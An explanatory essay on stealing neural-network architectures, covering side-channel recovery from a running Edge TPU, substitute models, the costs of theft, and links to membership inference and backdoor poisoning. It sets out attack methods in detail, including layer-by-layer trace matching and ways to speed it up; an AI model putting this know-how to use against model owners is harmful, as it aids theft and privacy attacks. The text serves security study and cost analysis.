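# Stealing a model's architecture to build a cheap substitute, and what it means for membership inference and data poisoning

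## What does it mean to steal a model's architecture?

Model extraction, or model stealing, means copying a trained machine-learning model against its owner's wishes. The owner may sell access over the internet, where customers send inputs and get answers back, or may ship the model inside a phone or a camera. Either way, the owner usually keeps the model itself secret, partly because it was expensive to make and partly because anyone who can study it closely may find ways to attack it.

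*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several things an attacker may want, including a working imitation of the model, its exact learned numbers, its design and even samples of its training data. One view in this research is that an attacker who recovers first the design and then the learned numbers gets a close substitute for far less than the original cost. The substitute then helps with membership inference, which threatens the privacy of the people in the training data, and with data poisoning, which tampers with the training data itself. This argument conflates several things, and a small network is enough to show how they differ.

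### A small network, taken apart

fchollet's *Simple MNIST convnet* (2015) is a short teaching program for Keras, a library for building neural networks. Its network takes a grey image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, and returns ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The image passes through a chain of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before. A convolutional layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. A pooling layer shrinks the result by keeping only the largest value in each block. The last layer is fully connected: every number that reaches it feeds into each of the ten outputs. The teaching notes *Example CNN ConvNet* count the learned numbers layer by layer.

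| Layer | Structural hyperparameters | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 32 filters, kernel size 3×3, stride 1, no padding, ReLU | 26×26×32 | 3×3×1×32 + 32 = 320 |
| Max pooling | 2×2 blocks, stride 2 | 13×13×32 | 0 |
| Convolution | 64 filters, kernel size 3×3, stride 1, no padding, ReLU | 11×11×64 | 3×3×32×64 + 64 = 18,496 |
| Max pooling | 2×2 blocks, stride 2 | 5×5×64 | 0 |
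| Fully connected | 10 outputs, softmax | 10 | 1,600×10 + 10 = 16,010 |

The first two columns show the *architecture*, which consists of the layers, their types and sizes, and how they connect. The settings that specify it are called *structural hyperparameters*. Kernel size is the width and height of a filter, stride is how far the filter moves at each step, and padding is a border of zeros around the image. The activation function is a fixed rule applied to each result. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns ten raw scores into probabilities that add up to one.

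The last column counts the 34,826 *weights*, the numbers that the network learns. (The figure after each plus sign counts the biases, constants that the layer adds to its sums.) Before training, the weights are random and the network guesses the right digit about one time in ten. A thief who has only the architecture is in the same position, because he knows where each weight belongs but not its value.

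*Training hyperparameters* are the settings of the learning process. Here they include a batch size of 128 images, 15 passes through the data, and Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights. They also include dropout, which sets a random half of the values entering the last layer to zero, but only during training. The *training data* are 54,000 images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, with another 6,000 held back to check progress. The finished network classifies 99.2% of the test images correctly.

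Researchers use "hyperparameter stealing" for two different attacks. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) use it for recovering the architecture of networks running on a Google chip. Others use it for stealing training settings such as the regularisation strength λ, which fixes how heavily training penalises large weights. Zhao and colleagues explain that, at the end of training, the data and the penalty pull the weights equally in opposite directions, so ∇L(θ) + λ∇R(θ) = 0, where θ stands for the weights, L for the error on the data and R for the penalty. Someone who already has the architecture and the weights can solve this equation for λ. An attacker therefore tends to steal training settings last, after the weights and the architecture, which is supposed to come first.

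### How close a copy?

The model under attack is the *victim model* and the attacker's own model is the *substitute*. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, set out four goals for a substitute, from the strictest to the loosest:

- An *exact copy* has the same architecture and the same weights as the victim model.
- A *functionally equivalent copy* gives the same output as the victim model on every possible input, whatever its weights are.
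- *Fidelity* is the probability that the two models give the same answer on inputs drawn from some chosen source, mistakes included.
- *Task accuracy* is the probability that the substitute gives the correct answer. The victim model's answers don't enter into it, and a substitute can beat the original.

Fidelity and accuracy come apart wherever the victim model is wrong. Take ten images, one of each digit, and a poor victim model that misreads four of them:

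| Correct digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6/10 | – |
| Substitute A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Substitute B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

Substitute A classifies the images more accurately than substitute B, but B copies the victim model more closely. B gives the same ten answers as the victim, including every mistake. To be functionally equivalent, it would have to match the victim's probabilities on every possible image. With 784 pixels and 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images. Jagielski and colleagues show that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, so no known fast method works in every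 case.

For a good victim model, the gap on ordinary inputs is much smaller than it looks in the table. Two models agree whenever both are right, so models with accuracies *a* and *b* agree on at least a fraction *a* + *b* − 1 of inputs. Any two networks that read 99.2% of the test digits correctly agree on at least 98.4% of them, whatever their architectures. Fidelity becomes a separate and harder goal when the victim model is often wrong, or when the attacker cares about unusual inputs.

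Copying a model is also harder when the attacker wants to match more than its top answer. Two networks can both answer "7", one with a probability of 0.99 and the other with 0.55. Jagielski and colleagues count that as perfect agreement because they measure fidelity by the top answer alone. But they also say that attacks on the privacy of training data benefit from a substitute that reproduces the victim model's confidence. A substitute with a high fidelity score may therefore be less useful for those attacks than the score suggests.

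Someone who sees only a model's answers cannot make an exact copy of its weights. For example, suppose a neuron, a single unit of a layer, multiplies its input by 2, adds 1, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight of 3. An input of 1 gives 3 × 3 = 9. If the first two numbers are multiplied by ten and the last is divided by ten, the same input gives (20 + 10) × 0.3, which is also 9. The two versions match for every input, and the same is true for any positive scaling factor, so an observer cannot tell from the answers which set of weights the owner has.

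A model's answers also don't reveal the order of its filters. The 32 filters in the first layer of the digit network can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders without changing the output, provided the next layer's weights are rearranged to match. Adding a dead neuron, which never affects the output, changes the architecture as well as the weights. Answers alone can therefore at most narrow the victim model down to a family of networks that behave identically. For most purposes, any network in that family will do. But a chip still has to use time and power to compute a dead neuron, so hardware measurements can in principle reveal details of the architecture that the answers don't.

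### What an attacker has to work with

A *query* is one input sent to the victim model, which returns an answer to the attacker. How much a query reveals depends on the form of the answer. Jagielski and colleagues rank five forms, from least to most revealing: the top label alone; the top label with its probability; the few most likely labels with their probabilities; the probabilities of all labels; and the *logits*, the raw scores before softmax. Logits reveal more than probabilities because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so that amount can't be recovered from them. Owners can limit what a query returns and how many queries a customer may send.

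A *side channel* is information that leaks from the physical running of a computation, such as its timing, power use or radiation. Exploiting one doesn't always require physical access to the machine. In *Whispering MLaaS* (2023), Shukla, Alam and colleagues had an ordinary user's access, so they could send queries, see the top label and time the computation. That was enough because PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, took longer to max-pool some images than others.

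An attacker who has the device can do much more. Kurian and colleagues assume an attacker who can hold a probe over the chip while it runs, choose the inputs, load other models onto the same hardware and set the victim model's weights to zero where needed. This attacker does not need to see the model's outputs. These demanding assumptions are far more realistic for a device bought in a shop than for a model in someone else's data centre.

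The attacker usually knows the task beforehand and may have public data for it. He may also know the architecture without stealing anything. As Jagielski and colleagues point out, many image classifiers and language models start from a public model that the owner has trained further, and in such cases a stolen architecture could be of very little use.

An attacker's motive determines what counts as success. Jagielski and colleagues use *theft* to mean copying a model for its economic value. A thief wants accuracy on the task and doesn't need to reproduce the victim model's mistakes. In *reconnaissance*, the attacker builds a substitute to practise attacks on before targeting the victim model. This requires fidelity, because a weakness in the substitute is useful only if the victim model has it too.

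The best-known use of a substitute model is to prepare *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered so that a trained model gets them wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual procedure: the attacker trains a substitute, uses full access to its weights to prepare the altered inputs, and then tries them on the victim model. When an attack prepared on one model succeeds against another, this is called *transfer*.

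### The claim and its sources

A short paragraph in the introduction to *TPUXtract*, published in December 2024, gives the reasons an attacker might steal a model's architecture. It says that stealing the hyperparameters and then extracting the parameters (the weights) can create "a high-fidelity substitute model", and that the motive is to save the cost and effort of developing a model from scratch. It adds that model extraction "also assists in other attacks like membership inference" and "input poisoning". Kurian and colleagues cite sources for each of these claims, but not all of the sources fit the claims they are cited for.

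For the high-fidelity substitute, Kurian and colleagues cite Jagielski and colleagues, who worked out the weights of small networks from their answers alone. Kurian and colleagues did not target the weights themselves, and they list this among the limits of their attack. In their university's press release, NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, co-author Aydin Aysu makes a broader claim, that the team recreated "the functional AI model, or a very close surrogate of that model". The release also gives 99.91% as the accuracy of the recreated model. In the paper, that number is the share of structural hyperparameters recovered correctly, averaged over the networks tested. It does not measure how often a copy would give the right answer.

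*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), the paper cited for the saving, reports that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service can be made for as little as $30. The method was *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The researchers did not know the victim model's architecture, and the method also worked when the substitute had a different one. The paper is good evidence that copying can be cheap, but it somewhat undercuts the claim that the architecture is what makes it cheap.

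*Membership inference* means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals that the person has the disease. Kurian and colleagues cite two papers here. In the first, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), the attacker trains *shadow models* on known data to learn how a model responds to records in its training data and to other records. The attacker either knows the victim model's architecture and training algorithm or can train models through the same commercial service as the owner. When the researchers tested the attack on Google's and Amazon's services, they did not know the architecture. The second paper is the timing attack by Shukla and colleagues, who stress that it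 does not reverse-engineer the network's parameters.

*Data poisoning* means changing or adding training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. An adversarial example instead alters the input to a trained model and leaves the model unchanged. "Input poisoning" could refer to either, but here it means data poisoning, because the citation is to *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). In that paper, Chen, Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor in face-recognition systems by adding a few doctored images to the training set. Their attacker knows nothing about the model or the rest of its training data, which they present as the main advance over earlier work.

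These mismatches don't refute the claim, because an attack that works without a copy may still work better with one. For poisoning, NIST is a better source than the one cited. It describes attackers who prepare poisoned samples on a substitute and transfer them to the victim model, and calls this the most popular way for an attacker with only partial knowledge of a model to degrade its overall performance.

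## What does building a model cost, and how much of that does a thief avoid?

The owner of a model pays for four things. The first is the search for a good architecture and good training settings, where most of what engineers try fails. The second is collecting the training data and usually labeling it, for instance by marking which digit each image shows. The third is the computing for the final training run, which produces the weights. The fourth is staff throughout the process.

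A thief has a different list. He may recover the architecture, he may send queries to the victim model, and he has to end up with a set of weights, either by working out the victim's or by training a substitute of his own. The comparison looks like this:

Cost of building = search + data + final training run + staff

Cost of stealing = recovering the architecture + queries + computing the weights or training the substitute

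The thief saves the first line minus the second, less the cost of anything on the first line that the theft didn't give him. Most of the disagreement about how much model theft saves is about how large those remaining costs are.

### Experiments cost more than the final run

In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues wrote that the cost of finding the best architecture, training algorithm and settings "often eclipses the cost of training the final model". As an example of a final run, they cited a Google model with 340 million weights, which cost $61,000 in hardware per run. They gave no figure for the cost of the search.

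Better numbers became available in January 2026, when two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed what they spent on computing for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, compares these disclosures with an estimate for OpenAI. The last column below follows from the paper's percentages.

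| Company | Period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Other computing per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

A final run here means one that produced a released model. The rest of the money went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training examples that a model generates), basic research, and models that the companies never released.

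Companies rarely disclose what a final run costs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the number of arithmetic operations in the run:

Cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For most training, the assumed utilisation was 15% to 35% and the assumed rent was $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

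Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest training run of the period, by multiplying chips by hours by price, because it knew more about the data centre than about the number of operations. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at the same $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Middle values of about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 give roughly $390 million, more than 6,000 times the $61,000 in the 2019 example. The low ends of the ranges give $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

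The $5 billion is an uncertain estimate based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. Press reports put research computing at $1 billion, but OpenAI had spread that expense over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares.

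These are all shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between jobs. Final runs therefore probably take a larger share of operations than of spending. The main finding still looks solid, since it holds for three companies of very different sizes in two countries. Jagielski and colleagues' remark was true of companies that train large models, at least in 2024 and 2025.

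### Staff, data and the bills for 2026

Much less public information is available about spending on staff and data than on computing. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, a newsletter article from Where's Your Ed At based on audited accounts, puts OpenAI's total research and development cost for 2024 at $7.81 billion. Subtracting Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion for computing leaves about $2.8 billion for other costs. The total is therefore roughly 6% final runs, 58% other computing and 36% staff, data and everything else. These shares could be off by several points, because the two sources may define "research and development" differently.

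TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, presumably mostly for computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total expenses that year were about $9.7 billion, with $4.1 billion (42%) spent on training and $2.7 billion (28%) on running the models for customers. The remaining 30% covered staff, data, sales and other expenses. None of these accounts separates the cost of data from the cost of people. Jagielski and colleagues call data collection expensive but don't give a figure.

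The totals for 2026 are far larger and less detailed. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion, about 53% of its operating costs, on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion more in the third quarter, Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. These sums combine research with the cost of serving customers, so we can't tell from them how much went to experiments.

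Denain and Wu's formula can be used to guess the cost of one final run. Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. On H100 chips at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, that many operations would cost about $2.1 billion, or 4% of OpenAI's $50 billion. The actual cost was probably lower, because newer chips perform more operations per dollar. A small share would fit Epoch AI's observation, after the release of GPT-5, that the supply of computing had grown faster than the training runs.

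### What a stolen architecture removes

In these figures, 90% of the spending goes on finding out what works, but a thief who steals the architecture can't avoid all of it, because the architecture is only a small part of what the experiments produce. The experiments also settle which training data to use, in what proportions, and with which training settings. Part of the budget pays for synthetic data, which belongs under data in the formula. None of this is visible in the list of layers. The remark by Jagielski and colleagues covers three things, of which the architecture is one.

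The cost of search covers finding both an architecture and training settings. Stealing the architecture saves a thief only the cost of the architecture search, along with the pay of the people who did that work. To avoid any other cost, the thief needs the victim model's answers or its weights.

| What the owner paid for | With the architecture | With the victim's answers | With the architecture and weights |
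|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an architecture | Removed | Remains, unless a published design will do | Removed |
| Search for training settings | Remains | Remains | Removed, as the thief trains nothing |
| Collecting data | Remains | Remains, but unlabelled data will do | Removed |
| Labelling data | Remains | Replaced by queries | Removed |
| Final training run | Remains | Remains, though often smaller | Removed |

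The third column shows why the victim model's answers are so useful to a thief. He can send it an unlabelled photograph and get a label back, so he benefits from what the owner spent on labelling. Jagielski and colleagues point out that this suits a thief particularly well, since he presumably has his own data to label. In their experiment, the attacker used part of a public collection of 1.3 million images, without the labels. The owner had trained the victim model on a billion labelled images, more than 700 times as many as in the whole collection.

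A thief who has the weights can skip nearly all the work of building the model. But he can't use them without the architecture, because a list of 34,826 numbers is useless to someone who doesn't know which layer each number belongs to. This is the best argument for treating the architecture as the first step. It may be valuable mainly because it makes the weights usable, and much less because it saves the thief a search.

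Denain and Wu argue that a company behind the leaders can skip many experiments without stealing anything. It can learn what works from publications and rumours, from the behaviour of the leaders' models, or just from knowing that something is possible. It should therefore spend a larger share of its computing on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. If the prediction is right, a stolen architecture is less valuable, because a rival can already get much of the same saving legally.

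### A small model with a secret design

Most models that a thief could reach with a probe are far smaller than GPT-4.5. Suppose a company sells a camera that spots faulty parts on a production line. Its engineers designed their own 20-layer network because the camera's chip is slow and the parts move fast. The figures that follow are invented, except for the computing price of $2 per chip-hour, which is within Epoch AI's range.

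The engineers trained 280 candidate designs for 50 chip-hours each, which cost $28,000 in total, and their pay for this work was $100,000. Another 20 trials to find good training settings cost $2,000. They took 100,000 photographs at 10 cents each and paid 40 cents for each label. The final run took 200 chip-hours and cost $400. Other staff costs were $50,000.

Three thieves want a network that does the same job. The first recovers the architecture from the chip, then collects and labels his own photographs. The second also recovers the architecture, but labels his photographs by running them through a camera he bought for $1,000. The third buys the same camera and trains a published design on its outputs. Recovering the architecture costs $10,000 in a specialist's time, assuming the specialist already has the equipment.

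| | Owner | Stolen design, own labels | Stolen design, victim's answers | Published design, victim's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing to find the design | $28,000 | – | – | – |
| Staff to find the design | $100,000 | – | – | – |
| Recovering the design | – | $10,000 | $10,000 | – |
| Training settings | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Photographs | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
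| Labels or queries | $40,000 | $40,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Final training run | $400 | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Other staff | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $230,400 | $112,400 | $73,400 | $63,400 |

Stealing the architecture cuts the cost by about half, and all of that saving comes from the search. The final run adds little to the cost at this size. A thief spends the least by not stealing the architecture at all.

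To a thief, the stolen architecture is worth the cost of his next best option, minus the cost of the theft. That may be far less than the $128,000 the company spent on its search. If a published network is accurate enough and runs fast enough on his chip, his next best option is free and he wastes the $10,000 he spends on the theft. If every published network is too slow, he would have to run his own search, and the secret could be worth close to the full $128,000. A secret design is most likely to be valuable on small devices with tight limits on speed, memory or power, which are also devices that an attacker can buy and take apart.

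The thief saves on labels only while the model's answers cost him less than the labels they replace. In the example, a query costs almost nothing once he has the camera, but an online service charges for each answer. At 40 cents a label and one cent a query, he would save a lot if he could learn as much from a few queries as from one proper label, but nothing if he needed 40.

### A model built on a published design

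Suppose instead that the company had used a faster chip and started from ResNet-50, an image network whose design Microsoft researchers published in 2015. Anyone can download it, along with weights already trained to recognise everyday objects. The engineers spend nothing on finding a design and only have to train the network further on photographs of parts. They choose the training settings by running twenty short trials of ten chip-hours each, which cost $400 in total, and the final run costs $20. The photographs, labels and other staff cost the same as before, so the total is $100,420.

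A thief who recovers this architecture, which he could have looked up, and uses his own labels pays $110,420, or $10,000 more than the owner did. If he instead downloads a copy of ResNet-50 and uses the victim model's answers as labels, he pays $61,420. That is $39,000 less than the owner paid, and the entire saving is on labels.

The thief learns only that this camera runs ResNet-50 rather than some other published network. He could have found a suitable design without the theft by trying the plausible candidates. Ten candidates at ten chip-hours each would cost him $200 in computing, so the secret is worth about that much to him. Knowing the exact design may be worth more to an attacker who wants to practise attacks on the substitute.

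Reuse of this kind is common. Kurian and colleagues tested their attack on 18 networks from a public catalogue for the chip, with tasks ranging from classifying images to tracking how a person is standing. Eleven of the 18 have MobileNet (another published family of image networks) or ResNet-50 in their names, because their makers adapted a published design to a new task. Using public networks is sensible for measuring accuracy, since the researchers need to know the true architecture to check their results. But because all 18 recovered architectures were already public, the experiment provided no evidence about what a secret one would be worth.

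An owner may alter a published design, for example by removing layers to save power or adding a new kind of layer. Only the alterations are then secret, and a thief avoids only the search for them. In the first example, if the engineers had started from MobileNet and tested 30 variants instead of 280 new designs, computing would have cost $3,000 instead of $28,000. If staff costs had fallen in proportion, to about $10,700, the whole search would have cost about $13,700, not much more than the $10,000 a thief would spend to recover the resulting design.

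### Published costs of extraction

Researchers have reported the cost of their attacks in different units, and the attacks yield different things.

| Source | Date | What the attacker gets | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orekondy and colleagues | 2019 | A substitute for an online image service, trained on its answers | As little as $30 |
| Jagielski and colleagues | 2019 | A substitute trained on the victim's answers | One-sixteenth of the queries that earlier methods needed |
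| Kurian and colleagues | December 2024 | The architecture, without weights | About 3 hours per layer |

At three hours per layer, the smallest network that Kurian and colleagues tested, with 28 layers, would take 84 hours. ResNet-50, which they count as 75 layers, would take 225 hours, and the largest, with 242 layers, would take about a month. The attacker would then have only the architecture, whereas the $30 bought a working substitute. It is therefore hard to argue from these figures that recovering the architecture is the cheap way to copy a model.

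Copying a model is not always cheap, because some networks take a huge number of queries to copy exactly. Jagielski and colleagues prove that an attacker needs on the order of *p*ᵏ queries to make a functionally equivalent copy of some two-layer networks, where *p* is the number of values each input can take and the network is 3*k* neurons wide. For 8-bit pixels *p* is 256, so a network only 12 neurons wide (*k* = 4) can need about 4.3 billion queries, which would cost $4.3 million at a tenth of a cent each. The networks in the proof are artificial. Each gives a non-zero answer on only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and the attacker has to search for that fraction. Ordinary networks are usually much easier to copy, and a thief who wants only accuracy doesn't need functional equivalence.

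The table lists marginal costs, meaning what one more theft costs someone who already has the skill and equipment. Kurian and colleagues used a motorised probe station, a high-end oscilloscope and specialised hardware for aligning their measurements, and they first had to work out how an undocumented chip behaves. According to NC State, the attacker also needs a second device with the same specifications. The $30 figure for the substitute likewise excludes the time the researchers spent developing the method.

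These fixed costs can make a single theft more expensive than building the model. Suppose equipment and training cost the thief in the camera example $150,000. With the stolen design and his own labels, he would then spend $262,400 on a network that cost its owner $230,400. If he spread the $150,000 over ten thefts of the same size, each would cost him $127,400, much less than building the network again. Hardware attacks on small models therefore make more financial sense for an organisation that copies many of them than for a competitor who wants one. Published methods and second-hand equipment lower the fixed cost over time, but a new chip raises it again until someone has studied it.

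### The owner's loss and the thief's gain

The amount a thief saves on development, say $100,000, has little to do with how much the owner loses. The owner spent the development money before the theft and still has the model afterwards. He stands to lose future income, and how much depends on what the thief does with the copy.

If the thief sells a rival camera at half the price, the owner may lose $1 million in profit while the thief makes only $300,000, because most of the difference goes to customers who now pay less. If the thief uses the copy in his own factory and would never have bought the camera, he gains and the owner loses nothing. The owner can also lose money when the thief earns none, if outsiders study the leaked model and find weaknesses in it. Fixing these, or replacing cameras customers have already installed, could cost the owner more than development did.

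Development cost limits what a thief will spend if he only wants a network that spots faulty parts, because he could build his own instead. The limit doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to slip faulty parts past one company's cameras, because he needs fidelity to that company's network, which a network built independently may not give him.

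## How can an architecture be recovered from a running chip?

A camera's owner can encrypt the file that holds its network, but the chip still has to do the network's arithmetic. Every multiplication switches transistors, which takes time, draws current and gives off a faint electromagnetic signal. Researchers call a recording of this signal a *trace*. The amount and pattern of arithmetic depend on a layer's shape, so an attacker can often infer the layers from a trace.

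### Why layers leave different traces

Most of a network's work is multiplication. For one image, a convolutional layer performs this many:

Multiplications = (input channels × kernel width × kernel height) × (filters × output width × output height)

A channel is one of the grids of numbers that enter a layer. A grey image has one channel, and a layer with 32 filters passes 32 channels to the next layer. In the digit network described earlier, the first convolution needs (1×3×3) × (32×26×26) = 194,688 multiplications, the second needs 2,230,272, and the fully connected layer needs 16,000. If a chip did multiplications at a steady rate, the second convolution would take about 11 times as long as the first and 139 times as long as the last layer. Real chips do many multiplications at once, so their times follow these ratios less closely, but the relation is still close enough that Gao, Qiu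 and colleagues (2023) used it in *DeepTheft* to work out the number of filters in a layer from a record of power use.

Duration alone does not settle a layer's shape. If padding keeps the output the same size, 8 filters of 6×6 need exactly as many multiplications as 32 filters of 3×3. But the 8 filters produce only a quarter as many numbers for the chip to store and the next layer to read. An attacker who can watch data move around the chip can therefore tell the two apart. He can also use a rule that every convolution obeys:

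Output width = (input width − kernel width + 2 × padding) ÷ stride + 1

For the first layer of the digit network, this gives (28 − 3 + 0) ÷ 1 + 1 = 26. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) combined such equations with the data traffic inside chips designed for neural networks, and recovered the architectures of four well-known image networks. An earlier attack using memory traffic had left 24 candidate architectures for one of the four, AlexNet.

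The shape of the signal also helps reveal the architecture. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes convolutions as trains of repeated peaks, ReLU as a sharp spike and softmax as a smooth curve. An attacker can recognize these patterns without knowing the weights, because a layer usually does the same number of multiplications whatever their values. The values affect the signal more subtly, and recovering them is a separate task that attacks such as *Kraken* (2026) attempt.

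### Matching one layer at a time

*TPUXtract*, the attack by Kurian and colleagues, recovers a network one layer at a time by comparing traces. The attacker records a trace of the victim model running on a Google Edge TPU, a small chip for running networks inside devices. For each layer on a list of candidates, he then builds a network with only that layer and records its trace on the same kind of chip. A program slides each candidate's trace along the beginning of the victim's and scores the match at every position. The best score identifies the layer and where it starts. The attacker makes that layer the first in his own network, tries every candidate as the second, and continues until he reaches the end of the victim's trace.

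The score is Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two traces rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. Suppose four readings from the victim are 2, 6, 2, 6. A candidate with readings 1, 3, 1, 3 scores 1, although its signal is half as strong, and a candidate with readings 1, 1, 3, 3 scores 0.

The best match for MobileNet V1's first layer was a convolution with 8 filters, a 3×3 kernel and a stride of 2. With that layer in place, the best match for the second was a depthwise convolution, in which each filter works on only one channel.

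The attacker has to rebuild the earlier layers because they determine how much data reaches the layer he is trying to identify. Kurian and colleagues showed this with two small networks that had identical pooling layers, one placed after a layer with 8 filters and the other after a layer with 32. The pooling layer after the 32 filters had four times as many channels to process, and its trace looked very different. An attacker who compared only the pooling layers could easily have taken them for different designs.

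This dependence could make the search hopeless. The candidates for a single layer are:

| Layer type | Combinations | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 9 filter counts × 6 kernel sizes × 2 activation functions × 2 strides × 2 paddings | 432 |
| Depthwise convolution | 6 kernel sizes × 2 activation functions × 2 strides × 2 paddings | 48 |
| Pooling | 6 block sizes × 2 types × 2 strides × 2 paddings | 48 |
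| Fully connected | 1,000 sizes × 5 activation functions | 5,000 |
| Total | | 5,528 |

An attacker who searched for two layers jointly would have 5,528 × 5,528 combinations to consider, or about 30.6 million. (Kurian and colleagues round 5,528 to 5,000 and get 25 million.) For 28 layers, there would be about 6 × 10¹⁰⁴. If the attacker solves the layers one at a time, each has only 5,528 candidates, which makes 154,784 for all 28. This smaller search depends on getting each layer right, or nearly right, before moving to the next.

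Earlier attacks, such as *DeepSniffer* on graphics chips, trained a classifier on known networks beforehand. Kurian and colleagues argue that such a classifier can't cover every combination of a layer with the layers before it. Their attack avoids this problem by recording the candidates during the attack itself. Running the candidates takes about 2.75 of the three hours per layer mentioned earlier, and comparing them takes the other 15 minutes.

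The attacker spends much of this time on unlikely guesses, because nine-tenths of the candidates are fully connected layers, which are rare in the middle of modern image networks. Kurian and colleagues suggest trying likely layers first and the others only if nothing matches well. Without the fully connected candidates, 528 would remain, and running them would take about 16 minutes at the same speed. The researchers did not test this shortcut.

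### What the 99.91% measures

In 14 of the 18 networks that Kurian and colleagues tested, the attack found every setting they scored. Its accuracy on the other four was between 99.4% and 99.7%, and its average across all 18 was 99.91%.

To score the attack on a network, the researchers wrote the network's structural hyperparameters as a sequence. They counted the edits needed to turn the recovered sequence into the true one, then divided by the sequence's length. For MobileNet V2, the attack got one of 308 hyperparameters wrong, recovering 963 nodes for a fully connected layer that has 965. The error rate was therefore about 0.3%, which gives a score of 99.7%.

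This measure counts all errors equally, so reading 965 as 10 would have lowered the score by the same 0.3%. The actual mistake hardly matters to an attacker who wants to train a substitute, and he could probably correct it. MobileNet V2 normally has only one fully connected layer, at the very end, with one node for each possible answer. An attacker who can see the model's answers could count them. Someone who wants to load stolen weights into the copy needs the exact number, because the weights for 965 nodes don't fit a layer with 963.

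The test networks were all public, which matters less here than it did for the question of cost. The attack does not learn from past networks, so MobileNet's fame gave it no unfair advantage. But public networks consist mostly of common layers, and the attack can identify only layers on its list. The filter counts on the list double from 8 up to 2,048, so a layer with 96 filters is not on it.

Kurian and colleagues say that an attacker can extend the list of candidates. Allowing every multiple of 8 up to 2,048 would increase it from 5,528 to 17,384, and the time from 3 hours a layer to more than 9. The attacker would also have to tell apart more near-identical traces, so accuracy could fall. The attack would be most valuable against a company with an unusual secret design, but the published results provide the least evidence for that case.

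### Connections and weights

The attack is weaker at recovering the connections between layers, which are also part of the architecture. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers take input from more than one earlier layer. An *add* layer sums two sets of numbers, and a *concatenate* layer places them side by side. Both are easy to spot in a trace, and one input always comes from the layer just before. The other could come from any earlier layer, and the trace looks the same in each case.

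Kurian and colleagues propose identifying an add layer's inputs by setting the weights of possible input layers to zero, one layer at a time. When the attacker picks the right layer, the add layer sums only zeros and its signal weakens. This worked in a small demonstration, but an attacker would need a way to change the weights inside the victim's device, which the researchers did not study. The method fails for concatenate layers because copying zeros produces the same signal as copying other numbers.

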